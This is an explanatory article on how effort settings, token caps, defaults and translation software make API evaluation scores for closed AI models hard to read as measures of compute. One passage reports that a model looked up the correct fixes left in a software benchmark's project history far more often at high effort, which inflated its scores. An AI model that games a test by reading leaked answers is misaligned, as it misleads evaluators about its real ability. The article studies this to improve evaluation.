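# Evaluating closed AI models through an API: why a setting may not measure the compute behind a score

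## What an evaluator sets and what the provider runs

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models without releasing them. A customer's program sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and the provider runs the model on its own machines and returns an answer. A model available only in this way is called a closed model. The provider keeps its trained parameters (weights) private, along with the workings of the service around it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and inspect it.

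Evaluators often want to know how much a score depends on the amount of computation behind each answer. With a closed model, they cannot set this amount. The large providers instead offer an effort setting, a named level in the request (such as low, medium or high) meant to make the model do less or more work. So evaluators run the same test at several levels and compare the scores.

In a typical result from *Bench the Weights* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can debug neural networks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 12% at low and medium effort, 20% at high and 24% at xhigh (extra high). The paper says that most of the gain probably comes from "working longer", because the model stopped after 7 to 10 minutes at the two lower levels and after 15 to 18 at the two upper ones. That may well be right, but other models' scores did not rise steadily with effort. On the same test, OpenAI's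 GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49% at low, 35% at medium and 50% at xhigh, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon did worse at xhigh than at any lower level. Noise accounts for some of this, but it is still fair to ask what changed when the evaluator switched the setting from "low" to "high".

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word, and providers bill by the token. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the tokens in it are called reasoning tokens. Providers usually bill for these but hide them or show only a summary. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a request rather than to train the model, and the most familiar way to use more of it is to have the model reason for longer.

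A token cap, unlike an effort setting, is a hard limit on output. Generation stops at the cap whether or not the model has reached an answer. OpenAI's cap counts hidden reasoning and visible text together, so a customer can pay for a request that hit the cap during reasoning and returned no visible text. OpenAI suggests allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first.

### From request to score

The evaluator sends a requested setting or leaves it out. The provider turns that into a resolved setting, the value it actually applies, which shapes the instruction that reaches the model. The model then generates tokens, each of which takes some amount of computation, and a grader turns the resulting answer into a score. Outsiders can observe the request and the score much more easily than the steps between them.

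The evaluator knows which setting was requested, but often none was. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reading professional charts and compared each model's "default" configuration with an elevated one. Eleven of twelve model families scored higher at the elevated setting, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 39.5% to 45.0%. "Default" here means that the request specified no level. Anthropic and OpenAI then apply the model's own default, which at OpenAI differs from model to model. For GPT-5.6 the default is medium, so the Sol comparison was between medium and max. Readers have to check the documentation to learn this, and "default" may mean a different level for the next model in the table.

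Sometimes the provider reports the setting it applied. OpenAI's API response has a field for effort, although it is empty in the documentation's sample of a cancelled response. For a related memory setting, which controls whether the model sees its own reasoning from earlier turns, OpenAI says the response contains the mode in force and advises customers to check it. Such a field is good evidence that the service did not drop or replace the requested value, but an outsider cannot learn from it how much compute the level stands for.

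According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the provider writes the resolved effort value into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it responds. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* gives an example from gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The whole setting is one line in the system prompt, "Reasoning: low", which the model has been trained to follow. Nobody outside the provider can read a closed model's full prompt, and even a copy of it would not show how much the model reasons, because an instruction like this does not set a fixed amount. OpenAI says that its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder on complex ones at every effort level.

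Token counts are the best evidence outsiders get of what the provider runs between the setting and the score. Each response comes with a usage record. The sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens, so the customer would see about 160 tokens of text and pay for all 1,186. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RELIC* that a closed reasoning model typically returns only its final answer, perhaps a summary, and these counts. Outsiders cannot check whether the 1,024 hidden tokens held a sound derivation or a string of guesses. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change state, found that settings with similar labels often went with substantially different token counts in different model families.

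The count is more complicated for agents, which work through a task over many requests and use tools in between. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that effort affects how many files an agent reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes, as well as how much it thinks. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, using software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level. Raising the effort increased the average number of calls to the model per task from 14.7 to 28.4. Since each call processes the accumulated history again, the charge for input alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60. Turning reasoning off can also increase the number of calls. On tasks that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it made 21.5 calls at "none" and 5.4 at low, and cost 4.58 times as much at "none". An evaluator who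 counted only reasoning tokens would wrongly rank "none" below low.

At the far end, the evaluator sees the answer and controls the grading. Even here the effort level can act on the score by a route that has little to do with the quality of the reasoning. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, split accuracy into two factors that anyone can measure on a closed model:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{finished}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{finished})$$

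Suppose that high effort raises the share of correct answers among finished runs from 60% to 70%, but a cap now cuts off one run in five. The score falls from 60% to 56%, even though the model does better on the runs it finishes. Something similar happened in *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, which allowed 20 steps per round. Moving from low to high effort helped five of ten closed models and made no significant difference to four. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0%, and it had hit the step limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds. The evaluators set that limit in the harness, the software that gives the model prompts and tools and collects its answers. A different limit could have changed how the effort levels compared.

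### Operations per token

Outsiders cannot observe the computation behind each token, but they can estimate it if they know the model. The standard rule of thumb is that generating $T$ tokens takes about $2 \times N \times T$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of active parameters, because each one contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtral-8×7B, for instance, uses two of its eight groups of expert parameters at a time.

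Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, note that the rule leaves out attention, the part of the calculation in which the model relates the current token to all the earlier ones. The cost of attention grows with the length of the text so far. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) puts the cost of one token at position $L$ at $2N + aL$, where $a$ is four times the number of layers, times the number of attention heads, times the size of each head. Adding this up over $T$ tokens that follow a prompt of $P$ tokens gives

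$$C \approx 2NT + a\left(PT + \tfrac{1}{2}T^2\right)$$

for generation, leaving aside the cost of reading the prompt. The squared term is the one to watch. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, estimate that beyond about 4,000 generated tokens attention costs 10 to 1,000 times as much as the parameter term. Their figure counts the traffic between memory and processor as well as arithmetic, and the traffic makes up most of it. On arithmetic alone the gap would be much smaller, but in either case doubling the length of a long answer can more than double the cost.

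*cua-speedrun* (2026) measures how fast agents complete tasks on a computer. On 13 tasks that OpenAI's Astra completed at every effort level, it generated 7,878 tokens at low effort and 14,359 at xhigh, or 1.82 times as many. The ratio of computation may have been different.

If the same model ran both times and attention took almost no computation, the ratio of computation is also 1.82. If attention took nearly all the computation, the prompt was short and each run was one continuous text, the squared term dominates and the ratio is 1.82 squared, or about 3.3. Mixtures of the two fall in between, so with one model, one attempt and one continuous text, generation at xhigh took between 1.8 and 3.3 times the computation, whatever $N$ is. However, an outsider can't rely on these assumptions.

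One of these assumptions is false, because an agent's run is not a single continuous text. Astra carried out 147 actions at low and 223 at xhigh, and it also had to process the updated screen as it worked, which takes computation that the count of generated tokens doesn't include. The other assumptions depend on the provider. If low requests went to a variant with half as many active parameters, the parameter term alone would give a ratio of 3.6. If xhigh instead ran four attempts in parallel and the usage record covered only the one the customer received, the ratio would be 7.3. The provider might also run one level at lower numerical precision, using fewer digits per number. The number of operations would stay the same, but each would use fewer resources and be slightly less exact. There is no evidence that OpenAI does any of this with Astra's effort levels, but if it did, an outsider would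 still see the same two numbers, 7,878 and 14,359.

Providers of closed models rarely publish $N$, the precision, the number of parallel attempts or the rules for routing requests between models. OpenAI's documentation of its "pro" mode, a setting separate from effort, is typical of what they do publish. It states that the mode "performs more model work than standard mode" and that the customer pays for the tokens, but doesn't specify what the work is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the most opaque topics. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Training compute is separate from the compute used to answer requests, but companies that won't publish one figure for a whole training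 run seem unlikely to publish one for each request.

### The effect of the setting and the effect of compute

An evaluator who compares scores at the "low" and "high" settings may want to measure the effect of the setting or the effect of compute. The effect of the setting is how the score changes when a user selects "high" instead of "low" on a given date. The effect of compute is how extra computation changes performance. The same experiment appears to measure both, which is presumably why papers shift from one to the other.

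An evaluator can measure the effect of the setting without knowing the provider's internals. The evaluator runs the same tasks at both levels, over the same days and through the same harness, with enough repeats to average out the noise, then compares the average scores. *Bench the Weights* estimates a difference of 12 percentage points between low and xhigh for Claude Sonnet 5.5. This estimate helps anyone deciding which level to pay for, and it would still hold for that model, on that test, in that month, even if the provider were doing something unexpected behind the label. Attributing the difference to the model "working longer" is a claim about the cause. That claim rests on elapsed time, which for an agent that runs code includes the time the code takes.

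The same distinction arises in clinical trials. Researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or to no drug, and some patients assigned the drug never take it. Comparing the two groups as assigned gives the effect of being assigned the drug, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. Suppose assignment raises the recovery rate by 6 percentage points. If 60% of the assigned patients took the drug and nobody in the other group did, the effect on those who took it is 6 divided by 0.6, or 10 points. This calculation requires a record of who took the drug, and it is valid only if assignment affected recovery solely through the drug. If the assigned patients also got extra nurse visits that helped them recover, some of the 10 points are due to the visits.

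The corresponding sum for an effort setting is

$$\frac{S_{\text{high}} - S_{\text{low}}}{C_{\text{high}} - C_{\text{low}}}$$

with $S$ for score and $C$ for computation. The evaluator can measure the top line. For the bottom line there is the usage record, which is like a count of pills with no strength printed on the packet. Kaiser and colleagues, who use generated tokens as their main measure of cost, say in so many words that these "are not total compute".

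In the original version of one software benchmark, the project history contained the correct fix for each task. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. When they removed the history and restricted network access, the model's success rate at xhigh dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%. A good part of the apparent gain from higher effort came from looking up the answer.

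Looking up answers also uses extra computation, so it counts toward the effect of the setting. But if that effect depends on somebody having left the answers in the project folder, it is a poor guide to what more computation would do on a task where nobody has. To predict that from the setting, an evaluator has to assume that the provider ran the same model in the same way at both levels, that tokens across all the calls track the computation, that no cap or step limit cut one level off more than the other, and that the model approached the task in much the same way at both levels. Outsiders can check the assumption about limits from their own logs, and part of the assumption about method if they record what the agent did. They have to take the rest from the provider or infer it from models whose weights are public.

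## What providers say their settings do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish guides to their effort settings (Google calls its own "thinking level"). The guides describe what each level is for, in words such as "balanced". They don't specify how much computation a level represents, and they give no number of tokens for any level of the companies' current models.

Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". It applies to the whole response, including the visible text, so it still has an effect when the model doesn't reason at all. At lower levels Claude tends to combine several operations into one tool call, start work without announcing a plan and confirm the result briefly. At higher levels it may explain its plan first, summarise its changes in detail and write fuller comments in code. A grader who reads the answers and likes thorough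 explanations may therefore give the high-effort answer more marks, even if the reasoning behind it was no better.

Anthropic qualifies this general description in its notes on individual models. It says that changing the effort setting doesn't reliably shorten responses on Claude Opus 5 and barely changes their length on Claude Fable 5.2. So what the setting affects, and how strongly, depends on the model.

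Anthropic states that no effort level guarantees that Claude will reason on every request. At low effort the model skips reasoning on simple tasks, and at medium it may skip it on simple queries. Higher levels make reasoning more likely and longer. In an agent's run, the request that carries new user input typically gets most of the reasoning. Later requests that only process tool results may get none, even at xhigh and max, and reasoning per request tends to shrink as the conversation grows. Two harnesses that divide the same task into different numbers of requests could therefore get different amounts of reasoning at the same level.

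The wording of the prompt also affects how much a model reasons. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to get more reasoning, or asking the model to answer directly to get less. If a benchmark's instructions already contain a sentence like this, they can change the amount of reasoning without the recorded effort setting showing it. The effect varies by model. In Anthropic's testing, asking Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from reasoning at medium effort and above.

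OpenAI's description of effort is similar but covers less. It says the setting "guides the model on how much to think". OpenAI has a separate setting for the length of the visible answer, called verbosity, which it announced with GPT‑5 in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). A chart that puts Claude and GPT models on one "effort" axis therefore compares an instruction about the whole response, for Claude, with an instruction about reasoning, for GPT.

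OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* makes a firmer claim, that the setting "controls how many reasoning tokens the model generates". That is hard to reconcile with a model that adapts to the task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes evaluation software called Inspect. Its documentation page *Reasoning* warns that the level is only a ceiling for GPT-5.6 models. On prompts that a model treats as easy, it may write no reasoning tokens at all, even at higher levels. Suppose a model writes none on 60 items of a 100-item test, at both the low and high levels. Any real difference between the levels then comes from the other 40 items, so a gain of 4 points on the whole test is a gain of 10 points on those 40.

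Google used to offer a setting that was closer to a control on compute. With its Gemini 2.5 models, a developer sets a "thinking budget" in tokens, which for 2.5 Flash can be anything from 0 to 24,576. The budget is only a guide, and Google warns that the model "might overflow or underflow the token budget". With Gemini 3, Google replaced budgets with named levels. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025), which announced the change, describes a level as controlling the maximum depth of reasoning, and the levels as "relative guidelines" rather than guarantees about tokens. The lowest level, minimal, matches "no thinking" for most queries, but Google does not promise that reasoning is off.

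Anthropic has made the same change. Its recent models reject a token budget, and UK AISI now tells users of Inspect to prefer effort levels for both companies' models. Evaluators therefore choose a named level instead of setting an imprecise number of tokens. Effort levels are probably better for most customers, who want a good answer and don't care how many tokens it takes, but they are worse for anyone trying to plot score against compute.

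The token cap is the one firm limit in all three sets of guides. Anthropic applies it to each request, so an agent that makes 50 requests under a cap of 10,000 tokens can generate 500,000. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the cap as a "hard cutoff" that doesn't change how much reasoning the model allocates, so lowering it only cuts off the longest attempts.

An evaluator who varies effort also has to choose a token cap. Anthropic warns that Claude is more likely to reach the cap at high effort and above, and suggests starting at 64,000 tokens for Opus 5 at xhigh or max. One large cap for every effort level is safer than a small one, since a limit that the model never reaches shouldn't affect its answer. This holds for requests sent directly to these providers, but not for those sent through some of the intermediary software that evaluators use.

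### One label, several models

Default effort levels have changed repeatedly between model versions. The defaults in this table come from the companies' own guides, except for GPT-5.1's. That one comes from *ReasoningEffort type*, a page in the documentation of Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models.

| Earlier model | Default | Later model | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | medium | GPT-5.1 | none |
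| GPT-5.4 | none | GPT-5.5 | medium |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | high | Gemini 3.5 Flash | medium |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | Claude Opus 5.5 | medium |

If an evaluator's script never sets the effort, replacing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 lowers it by one level, as Anthropic points out. If the score doesn't change, the new model may be no better, or it may be better but doing less work. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 produces the opposite error, and probably a bigger one. By default, the older model runs without reasoning and the newer one runs with it, so any gain from reasoning is counted as an improvement in the model.

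Sending the same level to both models fixes this, but what a level means can change between models. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5.5's levels are "calibrated differently" and that a given level does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5. It doesn't disclose the direction or size of the change. It describes Sonnet 5 at medium as "comparable" to Sonnet 4.6 at high, but it is unclear whether that means comparable in quality, cost or amount of reasoning. If it means amount of reasoning, a comparison of Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 with both at high gives Sonnet 5 the advantage of more reasoning.

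OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-5 show that two models at the same effort setting can use different numbers of tokens and tool calls. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, GPT-5 at high effort scored 74.9%, while its predecessor o3, also at high effort, scored 69.1%. GPT-5 used 22% fewer output tokens and 45% fewer tool calls. An evaluator who assumed that both models used the same number of tokens would have understated the improvement per token.

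Recalibration can also distort comparisons of how much effort helps each model. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 keeps to its effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6, especially at low and medium, where it limits its work to what the user asked for. Opus 4.7 could therefore show a wider gap between its scores at low and high effort because it does less at low. An evaluator might mistake that gap for better use of extra computation.

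The available levels have also changed. "High" was the top setting when OpenAI launched GPT-5, but GPT-5.6 has "xhigh" and "max" above it. GPT-6 Astra rejects "none", and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers who used "none" to send "low" instead. A sweep from lowest to highest would therefore go from "none" to "xhigh" on GPT-5.4, but from "low" to "max" on Astra. Google's Gemini 3 Pro launched with two levels, "low" and "high", while Gemini 3.1 Pro has three.

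Turning reasoning off can also affect temperature, the setting that governs how randomly a model picks each token. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature value only when the effort is "none" and returns an error at every other level. On newer models, Inspect drops the temperature and logs a warning when the evaluator leaves the effort unset. Suppose an evaluator sets the temperature to 0 and compares GPT-6 Luna at "none" with the same model at its default effort. The first run uses a temperature of 0 and the second uses OpenAI's own value, so the difference in score reflects changes in both effort and temperature.

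Anthropic advises customers to test each new model across the levels rather than carry over an old setting. This is good advice for evaluators too, because they can then plot each model's score against tokens or cost and compare the curves, using the labels only to identify the points. Testing this way costs several times as much as one run per model, and tokens are still only a proxy for compute, but the comparison no longer depends on two companies, or two teams in one company, meaning the same thing by "medium".

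### Software that translates the setting

Evaluators often send requests through a framework such as Inspect, or a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, because it lets them test every model with one script. Inspect accepts seven effort settings for every model, from "none" to "max". Few models support all seven, so Inspect translates the setting for each model. This table shows the values it sends to four models, according to UK AISI.

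| Requested in Inspect | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek Flash | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimal | low | low | low | high |
| low | low | low | low | high |
| medium | medium | medium | high | high |
| high | high | high | high | high |
| xhigh | high | high | max | high |
| max | max | high | max | high |

Mistral's models have only two settings, reasoning on ("high") and reasoning off ("none"), so Inspect sends all six levels in the table as "high". A sweep from minimal to max on Mistral Medium 3.5 therefore runs the same condition six times, but the scores will still differ by chance. If the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the best of six runs beats the worst by about 13 points on average. Someone who didn't know that Inspect sends every level as "high" could easily mistake this variation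 for an effect of the setting.

The translation is reasonable, and UK AISI documents it in full. An evaluator who reads the documentation can run two conditions on Mistral and spend the rest of the budget on repeats. Charts that plot the requested levels can mislead readers, who have no reason to suspect that the points for "high" and "max" on Gemini came from identical requests.

Claude Opus 5.5 and the Fable models always reason, so when the setting is "none", Inspect leaves it out and the model runs at its default, which is medium on Opus 5.5 and high on Fable 5.2. In a plot of a sweep from none to high on either of these two models, the "none" point therefore belongs to the right of the "low" point. Sonnet 5.5 doesn't allow reasoning to be turned off completely either. Inspect sends it an option that removes reasoning at the start of the response but keeps short progress notes between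 tool calls.

Sometimes the provider also changes the setting after the evaluation software has sent it. UK AISI notes that DeepSeek runs low-effort requests to deepseek-v4-pro at high effort, which DeepSeek has said it will change. DeepSeek also treats a request for "xhigh" as "high", whereas Inspect changes "xhigh" to "max" before sending it. Two groups could therefore both report results for deepseek-flash at "xhigh" when the one using Inspect ran it at "max" and the one calling the API directly ran it at "high".

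For xAI's grok-4.20-multi-agent, the effort level determines how many agents collaborate on the answer. Because this changes the structure of the system, there is no reason to expect tokens from several agents working in parallel to relate to the score the way tokens from one agent's longer reasoning would.

### Budgets computed from the cap

Some older models take a token budget and have no named effort levels, so each tool converts levels such as "low" into token counts in its own way. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Inspect converts "low" to 4,096 tokens and "medium" to 10,000. Docker Agent, a tool for building and running AI agents, allows half as many tokens at "low" (2,048) and 8,192 at "medium" when it reaches the same model through Amazon's cloud, according to Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*.

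The gateway OpenRouter has no fixed number for each level. As UK AISI gives the formula, it computes

$$\text{budget} = \text{clamp}(\text{token cap} \times \text{ratio},\ 1024,\ 128000)$$

where the ratio is 0.1 for minimal, 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium, 0.8 for high and 0.95 for xhigh and max. The clamp raises any result below 1,024 to that number and lowers any result above 128,000.

Suppose one evaluator requests low effort with a cap of 64,000 tokens, and another requests medium effort with a cap of 20,000. The first gets a reasoning budget of 64,000 × 0.2 = 12,800 tokens, and the second gets 20,000 × 0.5 = 10,000. The low-effort request therefore has a 28% larger reasoning budget than the medium-effort one.

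When the token cap is small, different effort levels can get the same reasoning budget. With a cap of 5,000, minimal works out to 500 tokens and low to 1,000, and the clamp raises both to 1,024. The highest level can leave too little room for the answer. With a cap of 20,000, xhigh reserves 19,000 tokens for reasoning, so a model that used them all would have 1,000 left. That might be enough to answer a multiple-choice question, but not to write a long computer program.

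Under this formula, raising the cap to fix truncated answers also raises the reasoning budget. On OpenRouter, doubling the cap from 32,000 to 64,000 doubles the budget at every level, so a rerun has fewer cut-off answers but also allows more reasoning. To avoid this, an evaluator has to set the budget as a number or keep the cap fixed across everything being compared.

### Settings that disappear

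Software and providers handle a level that a model doesn't support in several ways. An error is the best of these for an evaluator, because the run stops and somebody looks up the reason. OpenAI returns an error when a request sets the level to "none" on GPT-6 Astra, and Google does the same for "minimal" on Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

Other software substitutes a different value and continues. LiteLLM, another program that relays requests to many providers, may reject a value that it treats as unsupported by a model. Inspect then retries with the highest accepted level at or below the one requested or, if there is none, the lowest accepted level above it. It logs only one warning, which is easy to miss in a run with thousands of requests.

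Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway with a shared effort setting. For Gemini 3 models, the gateway sends "low" as low and every other level as high, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Google and Vertex Reasoning*. A sweep over minimal, low, medium and high therefore runs at high, low, high and high. If reasoning helps on the test, the model will appear to do well at minimal, get worse at low and recover at medium. An evaluator might mistake this pattern for a property of Gemini. Vercel's documentation explains how to avoid the problem by using Google's native setting, which reaches medium and minimal on models that have them.

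In the worst cases, the setting does nothing. Docker Agent lets users set a level for xAI's Grok models and for Mistral's, and its check of the configuration file accepts the value, but the software never sends it. Docker says the setting "currently has no effect" on these models. Docker Agent also silently ignores the setting for models that run locally on MLX and SGLang, two of the programs it supports. Evaluators who use Inspect with open-weight models can have the same problem, since some of these models lack adjustable effort and UK AISI says the option then does nothing.

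Software can also drop a request to turn reasoning off. When a Docker Agent user sets GPT-5's reasoning effort to "none", the software sends no effort value, so OpenAI applies its default of medium. The model then reasons at medium effort, although the evaluator's configuration file records "none".

An evaluator can catch most of these faults by logging the request as it leaves the last piece of software they control. That is not enough with a hosted gateway, which translates the request on someone else's machine. It therefore makes sense to test closed models through the provider's own API where possible, at least for a few items, and to compare the usage records.

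### Documentation as evidence

The default effort levels in UK AISI's Inspect documentation differ from the providers' own for several models. Inspect lists GPT-5.4 as medium, while OpenAI says none. It lists the preview of Gemini 3 Flash as medium, while Google says high, and Claude Opus 4.7 as "adaptive", meaning that the model picks its own level, while Anthropic says high. Someone who ran GPT-5.4 without setting the effort and relied on Inspect's table would report a test of medium reasoning when the model had probably done none. Providers are the better authority on their own defaults, but their documentation is also only a description, so the usage records from the run are better evidence than either source.

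Google's guidance on levels varies by interface. Google lists low, medium and high as supported levels for Gemini 2.5 models in one interface, but says that the same models don't support levels in another. On its cloud platform, Google says, sending a level to a model older than Gemini 3 returns an error. These statements may all be correct, since the interfaces are separate products. A model's name and a level therefore don't fully describe a request, so evaluators should also report which interface they used.

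Providers also change their wording over time. In an earlier version of its guide, which used Claude Opus 4.8 in its example, Anthropic wrote that Claude "always thinks" at max effort and "almost always thinks" at high. The current version contains no such promise at any level. Newer models may skip reasoning more often, or the behaviour may be the same and the earlier wording an overstatement that was corrected. It isn't possible to tell which from the two versions, and an evaluator who relied on the earlier one to explain an old result can't now find out whether it was true at the time.

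Even a model's name can stop identifying the model that answers. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash automatically go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone who repeats an old test with the old name is testing the newer model, and can find the reason for the changed score only in Google's changelog.

OpenAI lets developers change the effort level partway through a conversation with its GPT-6 models. OpenAI says the effort field in its responses still shows the level from the original request after such a change, so an evaluator may see "low" in that field for an answer produced at high effort.

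Documentation is clearest about the rules a provider sets, such as which levels exist, which one is the default and what happens at the cap. Outsiders can test some of these rules, including Anthropic's claim that omitting the effort setting is exactly the same as sending the default. Providers say that models reason more at high than at low, but they don't give amounts. An evaluator who keeps a dated copy of the documentation can use it to report what the provider meant "medium" to do on the day of the test, but not what the servers did with the evaluator's requests.

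## How effort settings work in models with public weights

Someone who runs an open-weight model controls the server, so they can see every step between the effort setting and the score. The developer publishes the template that turns a request into the exact text the model reads, and anyone can count the reasoning tokens that follow. Many developers also describe the training. Developers have built effort settings in several ways, and none of the methods described here ties a level to a fixed amount of computation.

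### What the setting changes in the prompt

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models have the simplest design. A single line in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message, sets the effort level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model uses 5.1 billion active parameters per token at every level, so the levels differ in how much the model writes. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for US school students, it scored 50.4% at low, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high without tools. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, going from low to high raised its score only from 85.9% to 90.0%. On one of three health tests, it scored slightly lower at high (89.9%) than at low (90.6%).

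The amount of reasoning at a given effort level varies widely with the task. *BiasTrace* (2026) gave the larger gpt-oss model questions that test for social bias, and the model averaged 86 reasoning tokens at medium and 24 at low, where the median was zero. In OpenAI's tests, which mostly used high effort, the smaller model averaged more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem, over 200 times the larger model's average at medium on the bias questions. The higher effort level and the different model account for some of that gap.

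Other developers put different text in the prompt. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave its V4 models three modes, called Non-think, Think High and Think Max. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the software for Think Max adds a paragraph that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to write out its entire deliberation. A later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, uses a number from 1 to 100. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces a prompt containing "Reasoning Effort: 75". The prompt's only explanation of the scale is that a higher value means more thorough reasoning, so 75 does not necessarily mean 75% of any quantity.

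In Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the template turns reasoning off by adding text to the model's answer instead of its instructions. A reasoning model normally starts its answer with a marked block of reasoning. The template writes an empty block there, and because a language model continues whatever text it is given, it carries on as if the reasoning were already over. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that users can also switch modes by typing "/think" or "/no_think" in a message.

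*S1Arena-MM* (2026) separated the effect of extra text in the reasoning prompt from the effect of reasoning itself. It tested models on questions about images, video and audio, and produced answers without reasoning either by using the template's own off switch or by using the reasoning prompt with an empty reasoning block. The two methods give the same prompt for the Qwen3.5 models. For Qwen3.8-27B, the reasoning prompt has an extra line that sets the effort, and for Google's open Gemma 4 models it has an extra flag. Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma 4 models were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate on images and video with the reasoning prompt and an empty block than with the off switch, although they wrote no reasoning either way.

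The text that sets the effort level can change the score by itself, so a difference between two levels may not come entirely from the added tokens. The test is artificial because it pairs a prompt that calls for reasoning with no reasoning, which rarely happens in ordinary use, and the effect may be smaller there. Still, the effect measured in the test is as large as some of the differences evaluators report between effort levels.

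### How training gives the setting its meaning

A model that never saw "Reasoning: low" in training can't be expected to write less in response to it. Developers create this link between the setting and output length in two main ways, which they often combine.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The Qwen team fine-tuned its largest Qwen3 models on a mixture of answers with reasoning and answers that follow an empty reasoning block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller models learned both modes by imitating the larger ones. The largest model scored 85.7% on the 2024 AIME with reasoning and 40.1% without. The team also used different sampling settings in the two modes. For most tests, it penalized repeated words only when reasoning was off. That probably explains little of the 45-point gap, but it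 would matter for a gap of two points.

NVIDIA, the chip company, used answers from other developers' models to teach its own models a medium-effort mode. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra has a regular mode, a mode without reasoning, and a medium-effort mode that reasons with less compute. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the model first learned medium effort from answers that gpt-oss-120b had written at its own medium level. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that for the next generation's medium-effort mode, NVIDIA used answers that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had written in its low-effort mode.

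The second way is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. To teach effort, developers make the reward depend on length as well as correctness. NVIDIA did this for about 2.5% of Ultra's training prompts, and could adjust the resulting medium-effort mode by changing the reward's settings. That mode used about 2.5 times fewer tokens than regular effort, with about 7% lower accuracy across ten benchmarks. For 3.5 Super, the figures are 2.2 times and 9%.

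DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for its three modes, each with its own penalty on length and its own context window (the most text a model can handle at once). It then merged them, together with specialists in particular subjects, into one final model, so all three modes use the same weights. DeepSeek calls this step on-policy distillation: the final model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each next token. DeepSeek doesn't publish the size of the length penalties.

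DeepSeek also changed other settings along with the mode when it tested the finished models. On reasoning and knowledge tests, it allowed a context of 8,000 tokens for Non-think, 128,000 for Think High and 384,000 for Think Max. For mathematics, it also worded the prompt differently for the larger model at Think Max, "to elicit deeper reasoning". That model's mathematics scores at High and Max therefore come from tests that differ in learned behaviour, context limit and prompt.

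Moonshot's method for Kimi K3 penalises long answers more heavily. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka, summarises the company's technical report. On a simple task with a checkable answer, a correct response earned 1 and an incorrect one 0, but a response that exceeded its token budget earned −1. Moonshot first trained for max effort with generous budgets, then lowered the budgets for the high and low levels. It did this in three areas of work and merged the nine resulting specialist models. K3 launched with max as its only effort level (Kimi, 2026), and customers got the lower levels later.

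Training a model on effort levels does not guarantee that it will reason longer at higher levels. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a model with 27 billion parameters that offers low, medium and xhigh settings. Its median reasoning length was 82,000 tokens at xhigh. In a pilot of 64 samples, the median was 20,000 at low and 16,000 at medium, with no significant difference in score. With so few samples, the reversal may be chance, but the low and medium settings clearly did not produce very different amounts of reasoning on these problems.

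### A worked example

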